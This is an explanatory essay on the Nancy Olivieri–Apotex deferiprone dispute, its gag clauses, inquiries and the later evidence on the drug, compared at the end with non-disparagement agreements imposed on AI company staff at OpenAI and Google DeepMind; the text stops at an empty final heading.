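# The Olivieri–Apotex deferiprone affair as a precedent for AI safety researchers under gag clauses

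## What happened between Nancy Olivieri and Apotex?

In the 1990s Nancy Olivieri, a specialist in inherited blood diseases, ran clinical trials of the experimental drug deferiprone (L1 in the trial documents), sponsored by the generic drug manufacturer Apotex. She ran them at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, a teaching hospital of the University of Toronto. In early 1996 Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect in many of her patients. When she prepared to tell them, Apotex shut the trials down and warned her of legal action if she told patients or anyone else. She told them anyway, and a year later she reported a second risk, damage to the liver. The dispute came to involve the Hospital, the University and scientists abroad, and litigation went on until 2014. The affair is a candidate precedent for AI safety researchers because Apotex used a contract clause against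 a researcher who had found a risk in the company's own product.

Most of the documentary record comes from an inquiry that the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) commissioned from three academics, Jon Thompson, Patricia Baird and Jocelyn Downie, who reported in October 2001. CAUT had already taken Olivieri's side, so the three insisted on their own office, their own lawyer and a promise to publish their report unaltered. Apotex, the Hospital and the University declined to take part, but the panel had hundreds of their letters, contracts and memos. Its account of dates and wording is hard to dispute. Its account of motives calls for some caution, since Apotex appears only through its correspondence.

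### The disease and the pill

Thalassemia is an inherited disorder in which the body makes too little of one of the protein chains of hemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood. The severe form kills in early childhood unless the child has regular transfusions, but these bring in more iron than the body can get rid of. The excess builds up in the heart, the liver and the hormone-producing glands, which slowly fail, and heart disease is the usual cause of death. Patients therefore also need a chelator, a drug that binds iron and carries it out of the body.

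Deferoxamine, in use since 1962, removes excess iron well, but a pump has to infuse it under the skin for many hours at a time, typically five nights a week, starting in childhood. Teenagers and young adults in particular tend to skip it. Deferiprone was a pill, which would make treatment much easier. It was also cheap to make, which mattered because most people with thalassemia live around the Mediterranean, in the Middle East and in southern Asia, where many patients can't afford deferoxamine.

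Doctors have to measure the iron in the liver to know whether a chelator is working. They can do this with a biopsy or with a magnetic device, which only one laboratory in North America, in Cleveland, had. The ordinary blood test is easier but can be misleading. According to CAUT, Olivieri's Toronto trials were the only deferiprone trials anywhere that measured liver iron and examined liver tissue from the start. Both of her findings came from those measurements.

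### Three trials, three contracts

Olivieri began a pilot study in 1989, with public money from Canada's Medical Research Council, in patients who could not or would not use the pump. Early results were good. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration advised that a licence would require a longer follow-up of the Toronto patients, a randomized comparison with deferoxamine, and a short safety trial in a large group. The Medical Research Council declined to be the sole funder of the randomized trial and suggested an industrial partner. Gideon Koren, a clinical pharmacologist at the Hospital and Olivieri's co-investigator, approached Apotex through an old colleague, Michael Spino, who had recently joined the company and was its vice-president for scientific affairs.

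| Trial | What it was | Contract | Control over communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| LA-01 | Randomized trial of deferiprone against deferoxamine, 66 patients, nearly all in Toronto | April 1993 | Apotex's consent needed during the contract and for one year after |
| LA-02 | One-year international safety trial, mainly in Italy; Olivieri was a consultant and had no patients in it | June 1995 | Apotex's consent needed during the contract and for three years after |
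| LA-03 | Long-term trial in Toronto, continuing the 1989 pilot study | October 1995 | No confidentiality clause; under the protocol Apotex could review papers but not block them |

Olivieri later called signing the LA-01 contract a "very, very naïve mistake". The inquiry agreed that she and Koren should have refused the clause. It also said that University policy at the time let a sponsor delay publication for twelve months. The Hospital's research ethics board, which must approve studies on people, had approved the LA-01 protocol without looking at the contract, according to the inquiry. The protocol encouraged the investigators to publish.

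Both risks turned up in data from the LA-03 trial. The LA-03 contract had no confidentiality clause, and by its own terms it replaced any earlier agreement about those patients. CAUT therefore held that Apotex had no contractual basis for its warnings about those data. Apotex's first warning cited the LA-01 contract and the protocols of both trials, but not the LA-03 contract. This substantially complicates the usual account, in which Olivieri signed a gag clause in 1993 and broke it in 1996 for the sake of her patients. Schafer (2020), in *Institutional conflict of interest*, gives roughly that account in his main text and leaves the complication to a footnote.

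Olivieri also wanted to publish results from LA-01, which the 1993 clause did cover. The inquiry asked Daniel Soberman, a former dean of law at Queen's University, for an opinion on that clause. He thought it void to the extent that it stopped a physician from telling a patient about a material risk, which protects a warning to a patient more clearly than it protects a conference talk.

The clause's absence played no part in the dispute. Olivieri's lawyers argued from the public interest and never raised it, and the inquiry could not find out why. The Hospital seems to have waited until October 1997 to get a written legal opinion, which covered only LA-01.

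### The first risk

By January 1995, liver iron had levelled off higher than expected in six of the 21 LA-03 patients with enough data. By August, it had done so in ten. Olivieri and Apotex were by then arguing about monitoring. In the spring, the company had drafted a new protocol without the annual liver iron measurements, arguing that her published results had shown that the drug worked. She wrote the measurements back in. Between March 1995 and January 1996, she took eight patients off the drug.

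By early 1996 the count was twelve out of nineteen, leaving out two patients whom Olivieri had excluded because they had a milder form of the disease. Seven patients had liver iron in a desirable range. Of the other twelve, three had rising levels, six had levels that had settled above 7 milligrams per gram of dry liver, which is more than doctors want, and three had levels above 15, where the risk of complications and death is much greater. A drug that stopped working was itself a danger to these patients because every transfusion added more iron.

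Olivieri and Gary Brittenham, the iron metabolism expert who ran the Cleveland laboratory, took the figures to Apotex on 8 February. Spino judged from the same data that about three quarters of the patients were responding adequately. He pointed out that these patients had not managed to take deferoxamine, so he still considered the results favorable to the drug. On 12 February he agreed that the ethics board should see the data, but two days later he called a report premature and asked Olivieri to rewrite it as an interim note on "variability in response".

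Olivieri reported to the board in March. On 9 April its chair, Stanley Zlotkin, directed her to rewrite the information and consent forms for patients, and to inform the Canadian regulator and the patients' other doctors. Spino wrote to tell Zlotkin that he had acted on inadequate information and that Olivieri did not need to do anything further. Zlotkin did not withdraw the directive. On 20 May Olivieri sent the board the new forms, with a copy to Apotex. In her covering letter, she told patients that the drug had lowered body iron to acceptable levels, or kept it there, in only a minority.

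### 24 May 1996

Four days later Apotex ended both Toronto trials and Olivieri's LA-02 consulting contract, and demanded back all the deferiprone in the hospital pharmacy. As recently as 8 May, Spino had been asking her for a budget so they could renew LA-01. In the termination letter, Apotex forbade her and Koren to disclose anything to a third party without written consent, and threatened to "vigorously pursue all legal remedies in the event that there is any breach". Spino also left her a voicemail in which he called the statement about a minority of patients incorrect and said she would face legal action if she tried to convey it.

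Apotex had the right to end the trials. It defended the warnings by saying that this was a scientific disagreement. Spino told Brittenham in June that the company did not share Olivieri's assessment, so "we could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients", because it would misinform them. The argument has some merit, since a false alarm can lead people to stop taking a drug that is helping them, and many of these patients had no other treatment they would tolerate. Doctors at the other trial sites had told Apotex that her report did not warrant notifying their own ethics boards, though none of them had patients who had been taking the drug for years. In July 1996 a panel of four experts sided with the company. Apotex had chosen and paid all four, and two of them later made public statements that undercut the panel's conclusions.

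Nobody had to settle the science to decide what to tell patients. CAUT argued that an investigator who has a reasonable basis for thinking she has found a risk must tell the people in her trial, even if others disagree, because otherwise their consent to continue is not informed. Apotex could still have given its view, since Olivieri had offered to attach the company's letters to her report to the board.

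In 1996 and 1997 Apotex repeatedly said it had ended the trials because of the dispute over informing patients. In 1998 it told regulators instead that it had ended them because Olivieri had seriously violated the protocols. The inquiry took no position on whether she had, but it did not believe that this was why the trials ended.

### Emergency supply, and a second risk

The shutdown left patients without deferiprone. On 7 June Arnold Aberman, the University's dean of medicine, brought Olivieri and Apotex together. Olivieri wanted to restart the trials, partly to find out why the drug failed in some people. Apotex refused, but agreed to supply deferiprone to existing patients through Health Canada's Emergency Drug Release program, which allows doctors to treat individuals with an unlicensed drug. Olivieri would treat those who seemed to benefit, if they understood and accepted the risk and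 continued the same monitoring. Because they were no longer research subjects, the ethics board had no authority over their treatment. This point would be central to the Hospital's later accusations against her. In October Apotex stopped the supply again, and some patients ran out.

By late July Olivieri had informed the patients and their doctors. On 14 August she met officials from the Canadian regulator, and on the same day Apotex's lawyers sent another warning. Spino had just written that her allegations might affect "the commercial viability of this product". The officials would not promise to alert other countries where doctors were using the drug, so the way to reach those doctors was to publish. In December she presented results from both Toronto trials to the American Society of Hematology. Koren had told her he agreed with her findings, but in August he had taken his name off the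 work, saying he was in no position to face Apotex in a lawsuit.

At that December meeting Brittenham came across a study in which a chemical relative of deferiprone had worsened fibrosis, or scarring, in the livers of iron-loaded animals. He and Olivieri went back to the biopsies. Ross Cameron, a liver pathologist, reviewed slides from nineteen LA-03 patients, some going back to 1990, and by mid-January thought deferiprone was the probable cause of the worsening scarring in some of them. He then spent about two weeks checking his work, since a mistake would frighten patients needlessly and leave Olivieri exposed to Apotex. In their report to regulators, the three called the link probable rather than definite because the evidence came from following patients, not from a controlled comparison.

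Olivieri told Apotex and the first group of patients on the same day, 4 February 1997. A week later Apotex's lawyers asked her to hold back the report until a liver specialist chosen by the company had read the slides, and said Apotex would contest her right to publish if that specialist disagreed. She sent the report to the regulators on 24 February. By then all the children taking deferiprone at the Hospital had paused or stopped treatment.

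Doctors elsewhere were still prescribing deferiprone, and Olivieri had submitted a summary of the finding to a thalassemia conference in Malta that April. After further warnings from Apotex, she withdrew it on legal advice. Then she learned that Koren and an Apotex employee would present two papers at the same conference that used data from her trials and concluded that deferiprone was effective and safe. She resubmitted her summary, Apotex warned her again on 3 April, and she gave the talk a few days later. At least one group that attended, from Switzerland, later checked its patients for scarring.

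Apotex had been sending Olivieri about one warning a month. The last one that CAUT found is dated 26 May 1997, two days after the LA-01 publication ban expired. In August 1998 Olivieri and her colleagues published the liver findings in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and newspapers began covering the dispute.

### Why she had so little help

University officials acknowledged early on that Apotex was behaving improperly. Aberman asked the company to stop threatening Olivieri, but it continued and sent him copies of some of the letters. In July 1996, two Hospital executives told her that researchers should be free to share results, and suggested that Apotex submit a rival paper. One of them noted that the Hospital was "not arbitrator of scientific discrepancies", describing the dispute much as Apotex did. Neither institution did anything effective until January 1999.

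The most common explanation is money. The University had been seeking a major gift from Apotex since 1991, two years before the LA-01 contract. In the spring of 1998 they agreed in principle on $20 million for the University and $10 million for its teaching hospitals, which would have been the largest donation the University had ever received. The gift would help pay for a $92 million research centre whose federal grant depended on matching funds. The parties suspended the talks that autumn, after the press coverage, and resumed them in 1999. That year the University's president, Robert Prichard, wrote to the prime minister at Apotex's request about proposed drug patent rules that would have hurt the company, and he later apologised. Apotex withdrew from the agreement and eventually gave between $5 million and $10 million.

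That is a serious conflict of interest, but the evidence that it caused the inaction is circumstantial. Schafer reports that people speculated about the connection, and CAUT warned only that the effects of donations "may be pervasive and subtle". In the Hospital's case, there is also some evidence against it. Hospital executives and members of its foundation's board decided against taking a share when they learned in June 1998 that the donor was Apotex, and they cited the deferiprone controversy as a reason.

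The University's own publication policy was another obstacle. It allowed sponsors to impose the kind of one-year ban that Apotex was invoking, so attacking the clause would have meant attacking the policy. After the affair became public, the University said its policy would never have permitted such restrictions, but the inquiry found this untrue. The University announced a change to the policy in March 2001.

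Olivieri and the Hospital were also in a dispute unrelated to deferiprone. Her clinic treated sickle cell disease, another inherited blood disorder, and the Hospital, short of money, wanted to move those patients to regional hospitals. She opposed this, citing evidence that they do best with experienced specialists. The dispute escalated in the spring of 1996, just as Apotex was closing the trials, and by then some administrators saw her as a demanding and difficult subordinate. This probably explains the Hospital's conduct better than the donation does. The same administrators were handling both disputes, and the one over the clinic took up much of their attention in the second half of 1996.

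### What the defence association paid for

Until the summer of 1998, Olivieri's only effective backing came from the Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA), a mutual defence organisation for physicians. It paid for lawyers who answered Apotex's letters and negotiated on her behalf. It also agreed, one disclosure at a time, to support her if Apotex sued over the August 1996 meeting with the regulator, the December papers and the Malta talk.

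Each of these took persuasion. Before the CMPA would cover the December papers, two eminent blood specialists, David Weatherall of Oxford and David Nathan of Harvard, had to explain to Olivieri's lawyer why publication mattered. The association's lawyers were cautious because their job was to keep one client out of court, and she was safest saying as little as possible. They advised her to tell Apotex first and wait for its answer before telling anyone else, and to keep a record showing that each disclosure fulfilled a legal duty or an official instruction. This was sound advice for protecting her, but it gave Apotex advance notice and delayed disclosure, by two weeks in the case of the liver report to regulators. She departed from it in February 1997, when she told patients without waiting for the company's reply. CAUT's view was that defending the wider public interest was the job of the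 University and the Hospital, and that they should have paid for it.

### January 1999

The quarrel over the clinic escalated on 6 January 1999, when the Hospital removed Olivieri as director of its program for inherited blood disorders without giving her a chance to answer the charges against her. On the same day the Hospital, her employer, imposed a second gag on her by ordering her and three colleagues who had supported her, Helen Chan, Peter Durie and Brenda Gallie, not to discuss their concerns in public.

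It lasted less than three weeks. Weatherall, Nathan, Olivieri's lawyers and two faculty associations intervened, and Prichard mediated. Olivieri and the Hospital signed an agreement on 25 January, thirty-two months after Apotex's first warning. She regained authority over her patients' care and her research, and the Hospital withdrew the orders to stay silent. The Hospital also agreed to pay for her defence if Apotex sued her over past events and the CMPA refused to cover her.

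## What did the inquiries conclude, and was she right about the drug?

Two reviews inside the Hospital went against Olivieri. An outside inquiry and her professional regulator then cleared her, and the University dropped the last charges in January 2002. None of these bodies set out to decide whether deferiprone was a good drug. Later evidence gives much stronger support to her warning that the drug fails in many patients than to her warning that it scars the liver.

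### The Naimark Review

The Hospital's board commissioned the first review in September 1998, a few weeks after newspapers picked up the story. It chose Arnold Naimark of the University of Manitoba, where an Apotex subsidiary had its premises, and gave him three months. Bartha Knoppers and Frederick Lowy joined him late in the review. Olivieri and her supporters objected to how the board had set up the review and refused to take part when negotiations failed, so Naimark worked without her files. *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Thompson, Baird and Downie, 2002) points out that he also lacked the LA-03 contract, although Apotex had promised him all the relevant correspondence.

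Naimark reported on 9 December 1998. His main finding against Olivieri was that she had failed to tell the research ethics board promptly about the liver risk. Schafer's claim that the review absolved Apotex of wrongdoing is overstated. According to CAUT, Naimark never examined whether the company was wrong to threaten Olivieri, even though the Hospital had asked him to look into the release of research information.

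Whether she owed the ethics board a report depended on whether LA-03 was still a trial in February 1997. The board oversaw research, and by then her patients were getting the drug through Health Canada's emergency program. Naimark held that Apotex had withdrawn only its sponsorship in May 1996 and that the trials had run for another year. He relied on Aideen Moore, who became chair of the ethics board that July and said LA-03 had continued.

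This position has some basis, because the same doctor was giving the same drug to many of the same patients, and she later published what she learned from them. Naimark and his colleagues argued in a commentary of December 2001 that a protocol stays active as long as someone is following the plan. But the documents are evidence against this. Apotex told Health Canada that it had terminated both trials, and it took back the drug. Apotex also owned the LA-03 protocol, which required the company to supply the drug and monitor the study. Olivieri and her division chief sent the ethics board a termination notice for each trial, and the board stamped both as received on 1 August 1996.

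Under the emergency program, a doctor had to report bad reactions to Health Canada and the manufacturer. Nobody has produced a Hospital rule that required reporting them to the ethics board as well, and in their commentary Naimark and his colleagues wrote that they were still looking into it. Perhaps there should have been such a rule, since these patients lost a protection overnight while taking the same unproven drug, but that would be a criticism of the Hospital's policy, not of Olivieri. She did report to the board when Hugh O'Brodovich, the Hospital's pediatrician-in-chief, insisted on it, and the board proposed no change in the patients' care.

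### Undisclosed testimony and anonymous letters

On the day it released Naimark's report, the Hospital's board declared that Olivieri had "failed" in her duty and sent the matter to the Medical Advisory Committee, the Hospital's disciplinary body. Koren and O'Brodovich then added new accusations, telling the committee that the liver biopsies she had arranged in early 1997 were risky and unnecessary, and that she had done them only for research. Apotex had already made similar claims, and it had an obvious interest in discrediting the biopsies because both of Olivieri's findings came from them.

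The committee believed the accusations without showing them to Olivieri. According to CAUT, none of the committee's members had the relevant expertise and it consulted no outside experts. On 27 April 2000 the Hospital announced at a press conference that it was referring the accusations, now called "concerns", to the University and to the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario, which licenses doctors. Apotex later used the referral in court to defend its drug.

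By then the Hospital had good reason to distrust Koren. Between October 1998 and May 1999, newspapers and colleagues had received anonymous letters disparaging Olivieri, Chan, Durie and Gallie. The four hired a private detective and forensic experts, concluded that Koren had written the letters, and filed a complaint. He denied it for months and lied to the Hospital's investigator. In December 1999 Olivieri and her colleagues obtained a DNA match between saliva on the anonymous envelopes and on the envelope of a letter he had signed. Koren then confessed. On 11 April 2000 the presidents of the Hospital and the University disciplined him for "gross misconduct", which they said was sufficient grounds for dismissal, but they kept him on. The Hospital referred Olivieri to the College sixteen days later.

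The letters prove that Koren was hostile to Olivieri and willing to lie, but they don't prove that his testimony was false. CAUT established its falsity from other documents, including some that Koren had written. For example, he had cited Moore's statement that LA-03 continued, although he and Olivieri had jointly written on 25 May 1996 that Apotex had terminated both studies. In a 1993 book chapter, published soon after he chaired the ethics board, he had also explained that monitoring patients under the emergency program did not need the board's approval.

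Naimark could not have known about the letters, which Koren had only begun sending while the review was under way. The Medical Advisory Committee and the Hospital's board knew by April 2000, but CAUT found no evidence that they re-examined what Koren had told them. The University disciplined Koren again in 2002, over an article favorable to deferiprone. CAUT had found that he used data from Olivieri's trials in the article without crediting her or disclosing Apotex's funding. The College at first only cautioned him over the letters, but disciplined him in 2003 after an appeal board overruled it.

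### The decisions that cleared her

The CAUT inquiry worked for two years, had access to the files of Olivieri and her supporters, and published its report in October 2001. It concluded that the findings against her were incorrect and that the Hospital had repeatedly denied her a fair hearing.

It also criticized Apotex for changing its reason for ending the trials, and found that the company had changed its description of the trials too. In 1996 Spino called LA-02 a one-year safety study. In the 1998 licensing applications, LA-02 became the main evidence that deferiprone worked, and the two Toronto trials became supporting studies. LA-02 did not measure every patient's liver iron or examine their liver tissue, so the change made the trials with unfavorable results less prominent.

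The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario gave its decision two months later. Its complaints committee had appointed a panel with expertise in thalassemia, liver pathology, trial methods and bioethics. The panel found no fault in Olivieri's care of her patients. It found that she had been right to move them off deferiprone in stages, because the liver risk developed slowly and going without any chelator was also dangerous. The committee called her advice to have biopsies "not only reasonable, but commendable in the circumstances". Schafer and others have since applied "commendable" to her conduct as a whole, rather than to the biopsy advice the committee was describing.

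In January 2002 David Naylor, the University's dean of medicine, dismissed the parallel complaint. Thompson and colleagues count this as another exoneration, but Naylor had decided beforehand to follow the College's decision. The charge about the ethics board had gone to him and not to the College, so the College's panel never ruled on it directly, although the panel did find that Olivieri had told the people who needed to know. Her vindication on this charge, the one that began the disciplinary process, therefore depends mainly on CAUT's documents, which are strong enough to support it. The Hospital and the University reached a settlement with her in November 2002.

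### Her critics

CAUT was not a neutral sponsor, because it had been giving Olivieri substantial help since November 1998. Its ally in the dispute, the University's faculty association, provided her with lawyers. CAUT also paid the inquiry's expenses, though the three panel members worked unpaid. The panel criticized CAUT, but mostly for not helping her sooner. The College's decision is more reassuring because the College had no stake in the dispute and reached the same conclusions about her care of patients.

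Claude Daley, an engineering professor at Memorial University of Newfoundland, accused the inquiry of being one-sided in a letter that CAUT published. Daley argued that it had considered only Olivieri's duty to patients, when she also had legal obligations to Apotex and a responsibility to act in concert with her colleagues. Daley thought she had given them an ultimatum, but that is hard to reconcile with the record, since she showed Apotex her data three months before she submitted the new consent forms and offered to attach its objections to her report. Daley's criticism of the inquiry's reasoning is stronger, because that reasoning offers little guidance to a researcher whose colleagues honestly disagree.

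The most substantial criticism of Olivieri came from Miriam Shuchman, a physician and journalist who was among the first to report on the case. In her book *The Drug Trial* (2005), Shuchman argued that Apotex was wrong to stop the trials and try to silence Olivieri. But according to Maclean's *Book Review* (2005), she also portrayed Olivieri as abusive toward staff and said she had played down early signs that deferiprone was toxic. In 1989, for example, a study had found the drug toxic in mice and a British patient had almost died after losing white blood cells, but Olivieri left both out of a grant proposal.

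Shuchman's most serious claim was that some patients "would be alive if L1 had continued to be available in North America". She had found that thalassemia patients were dying at a higher rate in Toronto than in Britain, Cyprus and Italy, where doctors prescribed the drug widely. Maclean's noted that problems with the way Ontario delivered care might also explain the difference, and a comparison between countries can't separate their effect from that of losing the drug. Apotex itself withdrew the drug, against Olivieri's wishes and, according to CAUT, against the recommendation of the experts it had hired. Shuchman has better support for her claim that Olivieri's prominence shaped North American opinion about deferiprone afterwards.

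The Tyee (2005) reported that Olivieri called Shuchman's book a personal attack with numerous errors. In a follow-up Tyee article (2005), Schafer objected that most of the hostile quotations came from doctors and patients whom Shuchman did not identify. Shuchman had told Maclean's that many of them were afraid Olivieri would sue. In *The Olivieri Case*, Thompson, Baird and Downie complained that Shuchman repeated allegations already proven false and gave Olivieri's exoneration one brief paragraph. A review in CAUT's bulletin, *Book portrays Olivieri as more villain than victim*, attacked Shuchman's reliance on scientists with Apotex funding. That funding is grounds for caution but doesn't show that the scientists were wrong. Canadian Book Review Annual's review, *The Drug Trial*, was more favorable and pointed out that Shuchman also shows the company, the Hospital and colleagues wronging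 Olivieri. Shuchman's account of Olivieri's temper may well be accurate, but it has no bearing on whether patients should have heard about the risks.

### Does deferiprone work?

Olivieri and her colleagues published their long-term results in *Long-term safety and effectiveness of iron-chelation therapy with deferiprone for thalassemia major* (August 1998). Of the 18 patients who had taken the drug continuously for an average of 4.6 years, seven ended with liver iron above the level at which heart disease and early death become more likely.

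Researchers on better terms with Apotex saw failures too. Piga (2003), in *Safety and effectiveness of long-term therapy with the oral iron chelator deferiprone*, continued to follow patients from a one-year multicenter trial. Forty-seven stopped taking the drug because of concerns that the dose wasn't working, and fifteen interrupted treatment because their iron had fallen too low. Spino's phrase "variability in response" was a fair enough description of the drug, but a patient would not have learned from it that the drug might be failing.

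Her later data are more damning but harder to interpret. *Single-center retrospective study of the effectiveness and toxicity* (Olivieri, Sabouhanian and Gallie, 2019) used the records of 96 patients at another Toronto hospital network to compare deferiprone with deferasirox, a newer pill that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had licensed in 2005. Average liver iron rose from 10 to 18 milligrams per gram during treatment with deferiprone alone, and fell from 11 to 6 with deferasirox alone. Doctors diagnosed new diabetes, a known result of poor iron control, in 17% of the patients who took deferiprone.

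But nobody had assigned these patients to a drug at random. Those on deferiprone started with more iron in the heart, so doctors may have chosen it for patients with heart trouble. Several studies suggest that deferiprone protects the heart better than deferoxamine, although Olivieri and colleagues found no such benefit. Olivieri was also hardly neutral. That network had dismissed her as director of its program in 2009, and according to Schafer it began switching patients to deferiprone almost immediately afterwards.

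A more recent trial in people with sickle cell disease and other anemias was more favorable to the drug. Sickle Cell Anemia News' *Ferriprox Safe, Effective Over Long Term at Lowering Patients’ Iron Load* reports that deferiprone, sold as Ferriprox, was no worse than deferoxamine at reducing liver iron. That comparison covered only the first year, whereas Olivieri was worried about patients in whom the drug stopped working later. The evidence as a whole suggests that deferiprone controls iron well in some patients and poorly in many others, which is close to what Olivieri tried to tell her patients in May 1996.

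### Does it scar the liver?

The evidence for her second warning is much weaker. For the 1998 paper, three liver pathologists examined 72 biopsies from 19 patients on deferiprone and 48 from 20 patients on deferoxamine, without knowing the patients' condition or when each sample was taken. They could judge changes in scarring in 14 of the deferiprone patients and 12 of the deferoxamine patients. Scarring had worsened in five of the 14 and none of the 12 (P = 0.04). If it had worsened in four patients instead of five, the same kind of test would have given a P value of about 0.10, which is not statistically significant.

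The deferiprone patients also began with more than twice as much liver iron as the other group, as *Objectives and Methods of Iron Chelation Therapy* notes, and iron itself damages the liver. Olivieri's team adjusted for this and still estimated that each further year on the drug multiplied the odds of worsening by 5.8. But the confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 29.6, so the true effect could have been anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

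Wanless, Sweeney and colleagues studied a larger sample in *Lack of progressive hepatic fibrosis during long-term therapy with deferiprone* (2002). Three pathologists scored coded biopsies from 56 patients before and after treatment, on average 3.1 years apart. Average scarring did not change significantly, either in the 45 patients with hepatitis C, which itself causes scarring, or in the 11 without it. The 1998 paper had estimated that scarring worsened after a median of 3.2 years. If that were right, close to half of these patients should have got worse, and the average scores should have shown it.

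This study had weaknesses too. It had no comparison group and few patients without hepatitis C, and several of its authors had worked on Apotex's international trial. It can't exclude a harm that takes longer to appear or affects only a few people. Still, it is the better evidence of the two, and it makes a common, fairly rapid effect of the kind Olivieri reported unlikely.

### What the regulators did

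The European Union authorized deferiprone in 1999, but only for exceptional circumstances, because it lacked comprehensive information on the drug's safety and efficacy. By 2012 more than 60 countries had approved it, according to Argyres (2012), a drug reviewer in Oregon. The FDA turned it down in 2009. Olivieri and colleagues write that inspectors had found inconsistencies between the source data of the Toronto trials and the data submitted for approval. In October 2011 the agency approved it for patients whose response to other chelators was inadequate, and warned that no controlled trial had shown a direct benefit to patients.

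In 2020, according to Schafer, every country that had licensed deferiprone still treated it as a last resort. The United States no longer does. In 2021 the FDA extended the approval to sickle cell disease and other anemias, and the label no longer requires that another chelator has failed. The label's most prominent warning is about a dangerous loss of white blood cells, a risk doctors knew about before Olivieri's dispute with Apotex. In Europe, deferiprone on its own is still reserved for thalassemia patients who cannot take another chelator or do not respond well enough to one.

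### A reasonable basis

Under CAUT's argument from informed consent, Olivieri needed only a reasonable basis for believing there was a risk, so this later evidence does not settle whether she was right to speak. CAUT's proposed rule also counts a drug's failure to work as a risk. Confirming the risk first would have required the studies that Apotex had just shut down.

False alarms also do harm, and the liver warning may have been one. If so, Toronto patients gave up a pill for a nightly pump partly because of a danger that was small or nonexistent. For those who would not use the pump reliably, and for patients elsewhere who could not afford it, the alternative to deferiprone may have been no treatment.

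CAUT's rule sets the same threshold for telling patients, regulators and the scientific community, but its argument from consent covers only patients, who can weigh a disputed risk for themselves. A publication can change the treatment of people who never get that choice. Publishing is justified because other scientists can then check the finding, as Wanless and his colleagues did. If Apotex had kept the liver results secret, outsiders would not have known there was a finding to check.

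The rule is weak because it depends on what the investigator believes, and a careless researcher can believe something on little evidence. It works better if a reasonable basis means evidence that a competent colleague would take seriously even while disagreeing with the conclusion. Olivieri's warnings met that standard. Even the weaker one, about the liver, rested on biopsies that a pathologist had rechecked and on an animal study that supported the same concern. The standard also applies to reassuring evidence, so from 2002 a doctor passing on her liver warning would also have had to tell patients what Wanless found.

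## How do gag clauses and dismissals at AI companies compare with her case?

A settlement in November 2002 ended all of Olivieri's litigation with the Hospital and the University (The Varsity, *Olivieri saga ends with deal*, 2002), but her dispute with Apotex went on for another twelve years. The 1993 confidentiality clause had expired by then, and the two sides were fighting over a different kind of promise, which resembles the clauses at AI companies more closely.

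### A promise not to disparage

In November 2004, Olivieri and Apotex agreed to settle their defamation claims against each other. Apotex was to pay her $800,000. According to CAUT's *An attack on academic freedom* (2008), she promised in the same agreement not to "disparage" the company or deferiprone. Howard Brody's *Not Apotex vs. Olivieri Again* (2008) describes the promise as mutual, while CAUT mentions only hers.

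Apotex then resisted carrying out the agreement, alleging that she had broken it by disparaging the company, which she denied. In July 2007 the Court of Appeal for Ontario held that the settlement was enforceable and ordered both sides to comply. CAUT's *Apotex Inc a corporation above the courts* reports that the judges found "very little evidence" of a breach, although they left Apotex free to pursue the allegation in a separate case. A year later the company still had not complied, so Olivieri went back to court. Apotex sued her for disparagement on 4 November 2008. On 28 November Justice George Strathy ordered the company to perform the settlement, and Apotex appealed again in December. According to Consilium Scientific's *Nancy F. Olivieri, MD*, the last of the litigation ended with another settlement in late 2014, eighteen years after the first threats.

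In its 2008 lawsuit, Apotex read "disparage" broadly. It claimed that Olivieri had broken her promise even where she had only "acquiesced or consented" to criticism by other people. Its examples included a Wikipedia description of her written by someone else, a newspaper column that attributed no statement about Apotex to her, and a film company's description of a possible movie. It also cited her complaint to a newspaper that an article had got facts about her wrong. CAUT wrote that many of the other allegations seemed to rest only on her taking part in conferences about universities and the drug industry.

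CAUT supported Olivieri and presumably picked the examples that made Apotex look worst. Still, Brody, whose earlier post on the case had angered some of her supporters, found this account more solid than CAUT's earlier report because it seemed to come straight from court filings. Apotex did have a legitimate interest, since a company that pays to settle a dispute can fairly object if the other side keeps attacking it. But nobody could keep a promise that covers what strangers write on Wikipedia.

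A confidentiality clause covers information, flattering or not, and normally stops applying once the information is public, while a non-disparagement clause covers criticism, wherever the critic got the facts. Olivieri's liver findings were public after August 1998, so repeating them revealed no secret, but a lecture on the paper might well disparage deferiprone. It is also harder to know when one has broken a non-disparagement clause. A lawyer can compare a data set with the wording of a confidentiality clause, but whether a talk on research ethics disparages a company is largely a matter of opinion, and neither ruling that CAUT describes settled that question.

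The financial threat had changed too. In 1996 Apotex would have had to sue Olivieri and win before it could take money from her. After 2004 it owed her $800,000 and could withhold it, leaving her to sue for it.

Olivieri herself agreed to such a term and then went to court to enforce the settlement that contained it. But her findings were in print by 2004, and regulators had them, so she gave up much less than someone who signs on the first day of a job, before knowing what there will be to criticize.

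### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left the company that spring after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, refused to sign. He said he stood to lose equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth.

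OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published details of company documents that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. Altman had signed them, though he may not have read them closely. Within days OpenAI dropped the provision and told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise unless it was mutual.

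The email releasing one former employee lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the ban on mentioning the agreement. The former employee asked OpenAI for permission before saying publicly that the restriction was gone.

### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

On 3 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were protesting a lifetime non-disparagement clause. According to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026), many had signed it as a condition of getting the job, and dozens joined a discussion group about it. *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that two researchers had resigned in October over the company's military work, which led colleagues in Britain to check their contracts.

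Google answered that new hires will no longer face restrictions after they leave, but existing contracts stay as they are. OpenAI conceded more in 2024, when it released most of the people who had already signed. Google's change leaves out, for now, the staff who know most about DeepMind's current models, because they joined under the old terms.

Unlike OpenAI's agreement, DeepMind's clause comes at the start of employment, so a new recruit promises not to criticize conduct that has not happened yet. Kokotajlo had already formed his opinion of OpenAI when he declined to sign.

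### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

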